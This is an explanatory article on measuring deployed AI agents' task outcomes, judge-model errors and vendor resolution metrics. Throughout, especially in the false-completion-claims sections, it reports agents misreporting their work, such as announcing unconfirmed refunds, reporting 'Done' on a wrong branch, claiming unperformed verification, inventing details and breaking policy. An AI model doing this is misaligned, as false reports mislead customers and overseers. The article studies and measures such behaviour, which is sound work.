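# Feedback loops for deployed AI agents: measuring task outcomes, false completion claims and the cost of correcting errors

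## What a feedback loop for a deployed agent consists of

An AI agent is a software system that runs on a language model and pursues a task by calling tools, which may run code, edit a customer's record or send an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the maker of the Claude models of how people use agents, adopts much the same definition and acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. Tools make an agent's mistakes more harmful. A chatbot that misreads a question about refunds gives a wrong answer, but an agent can refund the wrong order and then tell the customer that the request was handled correctly. A feedback loop is the routine by which the people who build and run an agent find out how its tasks actually ended and change the agent accordingly.

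### Tasks, trajectories and the organisations involved

A task is one thing a user wants done, such as a refund for a cancelled booking. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task from a session, which is one continuous run of the agent, and allows a task to span several sessions. A customer who comes back on Tuesday about Monday's refund is therefore bringing the same task to a new session.

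The trajectory is the full record of the messages, tool calls and tool results from one task. It always contains what the agent told the user, but it may not contain the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

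Three kinds of organisation are involved in a deployed agent. The model provider trains the language model. The agent developer builds a product on that model by adding instructions, tools and the software that connects them. The deployer uses the product for its own tasks or to serve its customers. One company can hold several of these roles, as Anthropic does by training Claude and building Claude Code, a coding agent. The roles are still worth distinguishing, because the same model performs better in some products than in others. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies' actual business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

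The three also have different information. As a provider, Anthropic receives separate requests from its customers' agents and cannot reliably join them into sessions. An agent developer can usually record whole trajectories. The deployer is often the first to hear that the money never arrived, which is one reason the three need to agree explicitly on who acts.

### Why a test score does not settle the matter

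Before release, developers commonly test an agent on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. τ-bench, a well-known benchmark for customer service, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a second language model playing the customer from a written brief. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain all the information the task called for. Such tests are useful because they are quick and repeatable and put no customer's money at risk, but deployers want to know how the agent does with their own customers.

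Those customers leave things out. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people and kept the agent and the tasks the same. With people the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. With most of the general-purpose simulators it did better, and with the best of them it reached 77.8%. The simulated customers tended to supply a name, an email address and an order number in one go, where a person would typically ask for help with a return "under Sarah" and wait. The scoring rule also disagreed with the people it was scoring for: they judged 70.6% of the rule's failures to be successes, and 33% of its passes to be failures or only partial successes. (These were paid participants acting out a brief, with a single agent, so 63.6% is no forecast for real customers either.)

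Users also change their requests midway through a session. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users changed their goal outright in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code they kept, and in 8.0% of the others. Gradual refinement is far more common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 sessions that partly overlap with that collection, reports that developers rarely give a complete specification at the start and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced.

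Other people and software can also change the situation. Lia and Dipta (2026) varied the agent's surroundings in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, whereas Zhou and colleagues varied only the customer. In one example, an agent is booking a flight when someone other than the user sends a message changing the destination. In another, the booking tool fails without indicating whether it bought the ticket. Adding everyday problems like these lowered the performance of all 16 models they tested. They conclude that a score from a test environment without such problems is an upper limit on the performance to expect in use.

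Some consequences appear only later. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, followed a business-analysis agent through 4,393 real sessions. When users came back after a failed session, the next session repeated the old request in 38.6% of cases, against 6.4% after a success. A test that stops at the agent's last message misses these repeated requests. It also misses the users who never return, whom Ren and Ahn do not count as satisfied because, they argue, people whom the agent has failed silently are the first to leave. In coding, the delayed result is whether anyone keeps the work. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the versions that users saved. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build customer-facing agents, lists among its limits that evaluation ends when the builder submits its work, before any live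 traffic.

A deployed agent can get worse even when changes to it pass good tests, as happened with Claude Code in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product; the service that supplies the model to other developers was unaffected. Engineers intended one change to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after an hour's pause, but a bug made the software keep discarding it at every later turn. The agent therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Users reported problems, but Anthropic at first found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) records the same difficulty in August 2025. Continuously measuring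 the outcomes of real tasks might have revealed the decline sooner, though almost any average could obscure a fault confined to sessions left idle for an hour.

### The five steps

A loop that supplies such a measure, and does something with it, has five steps.

1. **Record the task.** Someone has to keep the trajectory of every task, including the abandoned ones. Hou and colleagues warn that a coding team which looks only at finished code is studying a biased sample, because sessions that cost money and produced nothing leave nothing behind to look at.
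2. **Establish the outcome.** This means testing the system on which the agent acted, independently of the agent's words. Looking for technical errors is a poor substitute. Ren and Ahn examined 107 sessions closely, with hard cases deliberately over-represented, and found some kind of problem in 55. Their checks on whether the agent had run correctly flagged 6.
3. **Count and price the errors.** The price has to be per task. Hou and colleagues sketch a team that sends long requests to a cheaper model and sees the price per request fall by 60%, while total spending rises. The team's records leave out retries and whether each task produced usable work.
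4. **Give each finding an owner**, meaning a named person or team with the authority to act on it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises matching each user complaint to its trajectory and sending the serious ones to the debugging team with that trajectory attached.
5. **Change the agent and measure again.** In a survey of 27 AI product companies, Lu and colleagues found that 63% had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products. Measuring once per release is not enough either: *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports on a deployed agent whose performance also changed outside the recorded releases.

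Hou and colleagues also describe a five-stage loop, but they count the agent's run as the first stage and have no separate stage for ownership. They argue that removing any stage leaves either a "log sink", which collects records that nobody analyses, or a "dashboard", which displays problems without tracking whether anyone solved them. That seems right, but they have not tested it. Their prototype covered 51 sessions, and they say it does not show any loop improving results. Ren and Ahn got further and corrected their own measurements seven times, but the three fixes they propose for the agent had not gone live when they wrote. For now, the main reason to include all five steps is what goes wrong without them.

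Suppose a customer asks a company's agent to refund a cancelled booking. The agent calls the refund tool, which returns "awaiting approval", but the agent writes that the refund has gone through. Nobody approves it. Eleven days later the customer complains, and a member of staff issues the refund manually. An agent made a similar false claim in *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work. It wrote that the bank's claim on a customer's property "has been released" when it had only asked a colleague to release it.

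If the company kept no trajectory, the member of staff has only the complaint, and cannot tell whether the agent called the wrong tool, the tool failed or the customer misread the reply. If the company kept a trajectory but did not check the payment system, it records the task as a success because the tool returned no error and the conversation ended politely. If somebody checks and finds the missing refund but nobody counts such cases, the team cannot tell whether they happen three times a month or three hundred, or whether they cost more than the fault it had planned to fix that week.

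An error can go uncorrected for months, even after its frequency and cost have been measured, if nobody is responsible for fixing it. When an agent announces refunds before they are confirmed, for example, the company may assume that the agent's developer will correct the wording, while the developer assumes that the company will speed up its approvals. If the developer then instructs the agent to announce a refund only after the payment system confirms it, the false announcements may stop. But the agent may also start passing simple refunds to staff, at a higher cost than the complaints, and the company would count the change as a success unless it measured the results again.

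### An example with 10,000 tasks

The calculations from here on use a larger invented example, a customer-service agent that handles 10,000 refund and booking tasks a month. All of its figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of how real agents perform.

| | Agent claimed completion | Agent reported failure or handed over | No clear claim | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Goal achieved** | 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 8,200 |
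| **Goal not achieved** | 600 | 900 | 300 | 1,800 |
| **Total** | 8,600 | 1,000 | 400 | 10,000 |

The table's rows show what happened, as recorded in the payment and booking systems, and its columns show what the agent said in its messages. Both are needed because neither can be inferred from the other. The user's goal was met in 8,200 of 10,000 tasks, which is a goal achievement rate of 82%. A company that counted the agent's claims instead would get 86%. The difference looks small only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The agent made 600 false claims and made no claim for 200 successful tasks, so the net overstatement is 400 tasks.

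The 600 are false completion claims, which the state of the system or the agent's own trajectory contradicts. Such claims can look convincing. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong branch, a separate line of the project's code, so the change the user had asked for was still missing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also found a clear mismatch between doing a task and reporting it complete.

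In the 900 honest failures, the user did not get what they wanted, and the agent said so or passed the task to a person. Some may not be the agent's fault. For example, this cell includes a customer who asks for a refund that the company's rules forbid and learns this from the agent. The 1,800 is therefore a count of unmet goals, and treating it as a count of the agent's mistakes would overstate them.

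The agent reported failure or handed over in 100 tasks that succeeded. For example, a booking tool might time out just after making the booking, so the agent apologises, and the customer books again and pays twice. In the 400 tasks without a clear claim, the conversation ended with a message from the agent such as an offer of further help. A quarter of those customers got what they came for, but the company could not tell which ones from the messages alone.

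## Recording tasks and establishing whether the goal was achieved

Every figure in that table requires someone to record the task and then check how it ended. This is fairly easy for a refund, because the payment system shows whether the money moved. Many tasks have no such system, so companies rely on weaker evidence, such as the customer's silence or the verdict of a judge model, a language model used to assess from the record whether the task succeeded.

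### What to record

Suppose the cancelled booking in the earlier example cost £180. A usable record of that task would contain the following.

| Field | In the refund example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message asking for the refund | Shows what the customer wanted, in their own words |
| Success conditions | £180 back on the original card within five working days | Give a later check something definite to test |
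| Rules in force | The refund policy as it stood that day | Show whether the agent had permission for what it did |
| Tool calls and results | A call to the refund tool, which returned "awaiting approval" | Show where the task went wrong |
| Final claim | "Your refund has gone through" | Allows a comparison with what happened |
| Versions | The model, the agent's instructions and its tools | Link a change in results to a change in the product |
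| Later events | A complaint on day 11 and a manual refund by staff | Reveal what happened after the conversation |

Someone has to write the success conditions before the agent starts work. A reviewer who sets them afterwards has already read the agent's account of the task and may simply accept it. A company with a few common types of task can write a template for each and have its software fill in the amount and the card from the booking. If the customer changes their mind during the task, the record should show the new condition beside the old one, with the time of the change. Otherwise a reviewer will later mark the agent down for dropping a request that the customer had withdrawn. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, 25.9% of the companies had no explicit criteria for evaluating their agents, and 70.4% relied on developers to do the testing as a side task.

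The record of each model call should include the model's version, since one task may involve several models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey of practitioners with 20 case studies, reports that 59% of deployed agents use more than one. Some teams keep an old model running beside its replacement because the new one would break part of the agent. The agent's instructions and tools need version numbers as well. All three changes behind Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 were in the product, so a record of the model's version alone would not have helped identify them.

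Later events can be linked to a task's record automatically only if the payment system, the complaints system and the telephone log all store the same task identifier. Without that identifier, a complaint made on day 11 about a refund is logged as a new case, and a member of staff has to match it to the original task by hand.

### Where a task begins and ends

A shared identifier is of little use until the company decides what counts as one task. A workable rule for the refund agent is to treat a new session as part of an existing task if the same customer wants the same thing for the same booking within 30 days. A different request would start a new task, even in the middle of a conversation.

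The choice affects the measured success rate even when the agent's work is the same. Suppose that 500 of the 8,200 successful tasks in the example needed a second session, and that every other task took one. A company that treats each session as a task counts 10,500 tasks. If it marks the 500 first sessions as failures, its success rate is 8,200 out of 10,500, or 78.1%. If it marks them as successes because the customers left without complaining, the rate is 8,700 out of 10,500, or 82.9%.

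Conversations have the opposite problem, because a customer may raise several tasks in one conversation. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges for its agent Fin at most once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*). This rule is reasonable for billing but less suitable for measuring performance, since a customer who asked for a refund and a new booking has two goals and may have achieved only one.

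Task boundaries are even less clear in coding, because one session can contribute to several commits (saved versions of a project's code) and several sessions can contribute to one commit. Baumann and colleagues could match sessions unambiguously to committed code in only 47.7% of cases, and limited their analysis of which code survives to those sessions.

The 30-day limit is also a compromise. A one-week limit would miss the complaint on day 11, while a six-month limit would delay the final figure and include questions that have little to do with the original request. A company can publish a provisional rate after a week and correct it after a month, as long as it labels both clearly and never compares one month's provisional rate with another month's final rate.

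### Who can see the record, and what must stay out of it

A model provider is badly placed to record its customers' tasks and establish whether the goals were achieved. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls from agents that other companies had built on its models. Some of these calls ordered financial trades, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, or whether they had gone through. It also could not see whether a person had later reviewed an action in the customer's own system. Sampling by call also distorts the data, because a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times contributes far more to the sample than an agent that completes a refund in three calls. A provider can learn from such data what kinds of action agents take, but it cannot calculate a goal achievement rate.

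The deployer has the payment system, so it could reasonably run the check itself and send the agent developer only the task identifier and the result. The developer can then find the trajectories of the failed tasks without access to customers' bank details.

Privacy is a serious constraint on what teams can record, since 69% of the agents in the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* retrieve confidential data. In one of the case studies, the team behind an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers relies on a contract that forbids the model provider to train on the medical records. The team still has to decide what to keep in its own files and who may read them. Anthropic faced a similar restriction in its study. Its researchers could not read the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it and validated the classifications against internal data where they could.

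SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues assembled, shows what precautions are needed to share records more openly. Although the projects were already public, the researchers ran one program to remove names, email addresses and telephone numbers and another to remove passwords and access keys before releasing the data. They did not collect images that users had attached to their messages.

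A customer-service company cannot copy this procedure unchanged, because if it strips every number from the record, nobody will be able to find the refund. It can replace the customer's name with a code but has to keep the booking reference and the amount, at least until the 30 days are over. After that it could delete the conversation and keep the outcome. Some customers may refuse to have their conversations stored, and the company should at least count those tasks, because customers who refuse may differ from those who agree.

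### State checks, reviewers and judge models

A state check inspects the system the agent acted on. For the refund, a program checks in the payment system whether £180 has gone back to the original card. It should check twice, once when the conversation ends and once when the five days are up, because a refund marked "awaiting approval" may or may not be paid.

The check must also establish who made the payment. In the earlier example, the payment system would show a refund for the right amount on day 12, but a member of staff had made it after a complaint. If the check didn't cover who made the refund, it would be wrongly counted as the agent's work. A state check also doesn't cover what the agent told the customer, and it can't be used when the task leaves no record in any system, such as when a customer asks whether she can take a dog on the flight.

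Sometimes the success condition itself is wrong. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs of the τ-bench customer-service benchmark and found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways of helping the customer. They also found that the simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to carry out the action, but the benchmark still recorded a success. Deployers should expect similar mistakes in their own conditions and read a sample of both passes and failures.

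People currently do most of the work of checking whether an agent achieved its goal. Of the 31 practitioners who answered the question in *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% used human review, 52% used judge models and 42% used checks based on fixed rules (they could choose more than one). The sample is small, so the percentages are rough. In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on monitoring, users' feedback and comparisons between versions. The study attributes the preference for human judgement to the kind of work the agents do. Developers can compile and test code, but the team behind the insurance agent finds out about a mistake only when an approval is late or somebody loses money.

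Human reviewers are often better than software at deciding whether an answer was appropriate, but they are slow, and two of the teams spent months collecting and labelling data. Reviewers also cannot know what is missing from the record. A reviewer who has only the conversation is no better able than the customer to tell whether a reported refund went through.

Judge models have the same limitation and are prone to accept a false claim that the agent makes confidently, but they can read every conversation. In SWE-chat, a judge model with the conversation and a summary of the tool calls gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success. When two people rated 100 sessions, 88 received an average of 50 or more. These close totals don't show that the judge rated individual sessions correctly, because they would also be close if it had wrongly passed ten sessions and wrongly failed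 ten others. Baumann and colleagues advise against taking the model's labels at face value.

All the case-study teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* that used judge models combined them with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and the team sent low-scoring responses to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the team would miss failures that had received high confidence scores.

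For the refund agent, the company should first run a state check on every refund and booking, then use a judge model for questions that system records can't answer. Its reviewers should measure how often the state checks and the judge model are wrong.

### What survives later

Some evidence, such as a reopened case or a reverted code change, arrives only after the agent has finished. SWE-chat is the most detailed attempt so far to measure a delayed outcome for agents in ordinary use.

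Participating developers install Entire, an open-source tool that logs their sessions with coding agents and links each log to the commit that followed. Baumann and colleagues then replay the agent's edits in order, label every line as the agent's or already present, and compare the result with what the developer committed. The 59.4% survival rate in the previous section is based on all the lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced itself. Without those replaced lines, the rate is 65.4%.

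The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, put the share of all agent-written lines at 44.3%, a figure that people still quote. The share rose by 15 percentage points in the release five months later, but that release covers a different mixture of developers and agents. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the proportion of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Nobody has worked out how much of the rise is due to these changes, so it can't be read as the amount by which coding agents improved.

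Both figures are probably too high. When a developer abandons everything the agent produced, there is no commit and the session never enters the collection. Baumann and colleagues show that their average success rating of 73.2 out of 100 would fall to 65.9 if these missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and deserved a score of zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. A smaller error works in the other direction, because a developer may delete the agent's lines and then use the same idea elsewhere. The researchers checked 100 deletions and found that the code had gone for good in 92 of them.

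Code that survives is not necessarily correct. Where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where the developer and the agent both contributed. Yet commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 suspected security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, as counted by an automatic scanner, about three times the 0.15 in jointly written commits. Baumann and colleagues point out that developers in the almost entirely agent-written sessions may keep more code because the agent understood them better or because they are checking less. The security figures make it hard to treat survival as a sign of correctness, since they indicate that developers do commit faulty code.

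The measure also doesn't cover anything that happens after the commit. If the developer reverts the change a week later, its lines still count as having "survived". To know whether the code worked, a team also needs records of later reversions, bug reports and test failures, each linked to the original task.

### When silence counts as "resolved"

In customer service, one delayed outcome is whether the customer contacts the company again. Vendors often use this to calculate a resolution rate, and some charge per resolution. They define resolution differently enough that two agents with the same rate may have helped very different proportions of their customers.

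Under the rules that Sher describes, Intercom counts a conversation as resolved by Fin if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and charges the deployer $0.99 in both cases. Assumed resolutions explicitly include frustrated customers who leave, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer does not reply, Intercom does not count a resolution or charge for one.

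Intercom makes an exception that is harder to defend when a deployer has set Fin to collect information before passing a customer to a member of staff. If the customer asks for a person but gives up after Fin requests the information, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Intercom has also misstated its own rules. At an event, it said that a reply from a member of staff after Fin's answer would prevent a charge. It corrected this in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, explaining that such a reply prevents a charge only if the customer has asked for further help.

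Intercom cancels the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even after the billing period has ended. That is a real safeguard, but a customer frustrated with the chat may well telephone instead. A forum user raised this possibility in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), another user asked for a measure of how often customers get in touch again, arguing that silence is not a reliable sign of success. The forum now marks that request as released. Such a measure is useful, but it can only include contacts that the company can link to the original task.

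Zendesk, another vendor, changed its definition in May 2026. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes a "contained" resolution, in which the agent handled a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up, from a "verified" one, in which additional signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Before 18 May, only verified resolutions counted towards the automated resolution rate, but now both kinds do. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 10 were small talk or system replies, 20 went to staff, 25 ended in contained resolutions and 45 in verified ones. The rate would rise from 45% to 70% without any change in the agent.

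Zendesk warned its customers that the rate might rise. It still bills only for verified resolutions and is recalculating up to two years of past conversations under the new definitions. A company's dashboard will therefore show a consistent series, but the figures will not be consistent with those in last year's board report.

Waiting longer does not always solve the problem. Under Zendesk's earlier published rules, an automatic reply with suggested articles could count as a resolution if the customer clicked on one and neither the customer nor staff wrote anything for 72 hours. A customer commenting on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* had checked 100 cases and found that about 30% were not resolved. The customer pointed out that staff may take more than 72 hours to reply in busy seasons. One company's informal check is weak evidence about Zendesk's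 customers in general, but it is worrying that the software appears more successful when staff reply more slowly.

Many vendors also use their own AI to decide whether their agent succeeded. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* calls this a conflict of interest, especially when the same measure determines the bill. It then recommends Fin's quality score, which is another AI assessment by the same vendor. A deployer would do better to check a random sample against its own payment records.

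In the example with 10,000 tasks, suppose that all 1,000 tasks in which the agent reported failure or handed over ended with a member of staff, and that none of the other customers asked for more help. A rule that counts silence as resolution would give a resolution rate of 90% (9,000 tasks), although the true goal achievement rate is 82%. Those 9,000 tasks would include 900 failures, made up of the 600 false completion claims and the 300 failed tasks without a clear claim. At $0.99 each, the company would pay $891 a month for these failures, before any deductions for customers who returned.

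### Goals reached by breaking the rules

Even that 82% includes outcomes a company might not want to call successes. In one of the example's 900 honest failures, a customer asked for a refund that the company's rules forbid. If the agent had paid it anyway, it would have met the customer's goal and raised the goal achievement rate.

Cao and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They ran three models released in 2025 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times each. A judge model then looked for violations in every run that the benchmark passed. It checked whether the agent had followed the company's policy, described the policy correctly, reported the data correctly, done what it claimed, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their direct questions. A run with any violation no longer counted as a success.

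| | Retail: original success rate | Retail: without violations | Airline: original success rate | Airline: without violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **GPT-5** | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| **Kimi-K2-Thinking** | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| **Mistral-Large-3** | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. Counting these successes as failures changes the choice of model. Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks in the original scores but clearly loses under the stricter count. Measured consistency also drops. GPT-5 passed 58% of the retail tasks in all four runs, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

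The kinds of violation differed by model. Mistral-Large-3 often invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly misstated or broke the company's policy. GPT-5 had fewer violations, and its most common kind in the airline tasks was taking actions that the policy did not permit.

Cao and colleagues inspected all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it in 93.8% to 95.2% of cases, depending on the model. They also confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen assessments. Most of the violations the judge found are therefore real, but these checks do not show how many it missed, so the true share of flawed successes could be higher. The judge was GPT-5, which also assessed its own runs, and this may have favoured GPT-5.

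A stronger objection is that the measure ignores severity. Telling a customer with no baggage the wrong baggage rule disqualifies a run, just as changing a booking without permission does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by their risk. Until someone does so, 78% is best read as the share of successes that contained some violation, not the share of transactions a company would have wanted to reverse.

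It is best for a deployer to record separately, for each task, whether the customer's goal was met and whether the agent followed the rules. A single score would hide which of the two had changed. The deployer also needs to store the policy that applied at the time, because a reviewer in June can't tell whether a refund in March was allowed if the only copy of the policy dates from May. If a company has never written its rules down, this check will miss violations of the unwritten rules that experienced staff know.

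### Correcting for a judge model's mistakes

A company that has to rely on a judge model can still correct the total for the judge's known errors. To do so, it needs the true-pass rate, which is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate, which is the share of real failures that it passes.

Suppose the judge in the example has a true-pass rate of 95% and a false-pass rate of 50%. It passes 7,790 of the 8,200 successes and 900 of the 1,800 failures. That makes 8,690 passes, so the observed rate is 86.9% when the true rate is 82%. In general,

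observed pass rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

and rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

With the figures above, that is (0.869 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 82%. This is the right answer because both error rates are exactly right. If the company wrongly believes that the false-pass rate is 40%, it calculates (0.869 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) and gets 85.3%, which removes only about a third of the error in the original 86.9%.

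A company could easily underestimate its judge's false-pass rate by measuring it on tasks that drew complaints. Complaints are the most convenient source of known failures, but when a customer has complained in the conversation, even a poor judge can see that something went wrong. The judge might pass 40% of those failures and far more of the failures that drew no complaint. The known failures should therefore come from a random sample of all tasks, with a state check or a careful human review to establish what happened in each.

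Such a sample has to be fairly large. If the company has 100 known failures and the judge passes 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the false-pass rate runs from about 40% to 60%. The corrected success rate could then be from 77% to 85%, even if the other figures are exact. With 400 known failures, the range narrows to between 80% and 84%. Because 18% of tasks fail, the company would have to check about 2,200 randomly chosen tasks to find 400 failures.

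Checking only the judge's passes, which are what the company reports, can make a bad judge look good. Most tasks succeed, so most passes would be correct even with a bad judge. In the example, the judge passes half of all failed tasks, yet 7,790 of its 8,690 passes (89.6%) are correct.

The judge's error rates also go out of date. For example, an update to the agent might leave the true success rate at 82% but make the agent describe its failures more persuasively, raising the false-pass rate from 50% to 60%. The observed success rate would then rise to 88.7%. Using the old false-pass rate, the company would correct this to 86% and announce a four-point improvement that never happened. It should measure the judge's error rates again after any change to the judge and any substantial change to the agent.

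The correction works only on totals. The company may now know that roughly 1,800 tasks failed, but not which of the 8,690 apparent successes are the 900 failures that the judge passed. To find those customers and give them their money, somebody has to query the payment system.

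## Detecting and counting false completion claims

When an agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, the customer stops looking for the money. If the claim is false, nobody at the company opens a case, and the mistake may stay hidden until the next bank statement. In the example with 10,000 tasks, this happens 600 times a month. To find those cases, a company first has to decide what makes a claim false, and researchers define this differently.

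### Three ways to test a claim

Some studies compare the claim with the resulting state. By that test, "Your refund has gone through" is false if the payment system shows no refund. Others compare it with the agent's own trajectory, so an agent that says it read a file makes a false claim if it never opened the file. Researchers tend to call the former "false success" and the latter "overclaiming". A third kind of evidence is the user's later objection, such as a developer's complaint that the agent never ran the tests. (In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes.)

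The tests can disagree about the same claim:

| Case | Resulting state | Agent's trajectory | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes a bug and says it ran the tests. The fix works, but it never ran them. | Supports the claim | Contradicts it | Does not object |
| The payment tool returns "success" and the agent reports a refund. The bank rejects the payment overnight. | Contradicts it | Supports it | Objects a week later |
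| The tool returns "awaiting approval" and the agent reports a refund. Staff approve it an hour later. | Contradicts it at first, then supports it | Contradicts it | Does not object |
| The agent refunds £180 and says so. The customer expected £200. | Supports it | Supports it | Objects |

OpenAI describes a case like the untested bug fix in its system card for GPT-5.6, which reports how it tested the model. While working on an internal research draft, the model wrote that it had computed and verified an equation, but it had done neither. When someone challenged this, the model found that its script had filled in the known answer. Checking only the number would have revealed no error, but the false claim still matters because a colleague who believes a result has been tested will probably not test it again.

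In the rejected payment case, the agent repeated what the tool had returned. The company should still count the false message the customer received, but to prevent another, it needs to fix the payment tool or change the timing of the announcement. Recording which test each claim failed helps the company decide what to fix.

A completion claim is false if the state or the trajectory contradicts it. An objection is a good reason to check both, but it doesn't make the claim false by itself. The customer who expected £200 may be right about the fare rules even though the agent accurately described what it did.

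All 600 false claims in the example come from tasks that failed. A trajectory check would probably find more among the 8,000 successes, such as when an agent books the right flight but falsely says it looked up the baggage rules first. The company should count these separately, since they don't leave a customer waiting for money.

### Choosing a denominator

The same 600 claims give three different rates.

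| 600 as a share of | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---|
| 10,000 tasks | 6.0% | How many customers does the agent mislead? |
| 8,600 completion claims | 7.0% | When the agent says a task is done, how likely is it to be wrong? |
| 1,800 failures | 33.3% | When the agent fails, how often does it report success? |

The share of tasks is the right figure for estimating what false claims cost. Staff who have to decide whether to trust a "done" message need the share of claims. The share of failures is useful for comparing the honesty of two models that fail at different rates, and studies emphasize it most often. It can be misleading by itself, since an agent that rarely fails may falsely claim completion in a large share of its failures and still mislead few people.

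### How common false claims are in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 trajectories from τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced the trajectories while working on airline, retail and telecoms tasks. The benchmark's check of the final state found that 1,730 tasks had failed.

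Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failed task for certain phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a completion claim, and wording such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" counted as an admission. This gave 616 false claims, 753 honest failures and 361 messages that matched both sets of phrases or neither.

The false claims were 35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all tasks, which is close to the invented example. They made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms. As a share of all tasks, they were about 10% for airline and retail combined and 0.4% for telecoms.

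One possible reason is that the simulated customer in the telecoms tasks can operate the phone and see whether it works. An agent that announces a repair too early soon hears that the customer still has no signal. If this explanation is right, a page showing customers the status of their refund might also reduce false claims. But the telecoms figure is based on 15 cases in one domain that differs from the others in many ways, and Advani presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

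The models also varied widely. False claims accounted for 13% of failures by GPT-5.2 and 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A deployer can't tell from these shares which model would mislead the most customers, because that also depends on how often each model fails.

The labels have errors in both directions. Advani checked 200 of them by hand and found that 92 of 100 false-claim labels and 91 of 100 honest-failure labels were correct. The 361 unclassified messages must include some false claims, and if all of them were false claims, the share of failures with a false claim would rise from 36% to 56%. The phrase search can also overcount, because it never compares the message with the tool calls. An agent that cancels a booking against the airline's rules and truthfully says so fails the task, and its message may still be counted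 as a false claim. Some of the failures may not be real failures. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people who had played the customer judged most of the original benchmark's failures to be successes.

Advani did not classify the messages from successful tasks, so the study does not report what share of completion claims were false. The share would be 7.0% if every successful task ended with a completion claim, and higher if some did not.

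A second set of tasks doesn't require the phrase search. It comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated shopping, payment and music apps and finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. Among 1,879 failed tasks with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. By Advani's counts, these agents wrote "success" about 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of those entries were false. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

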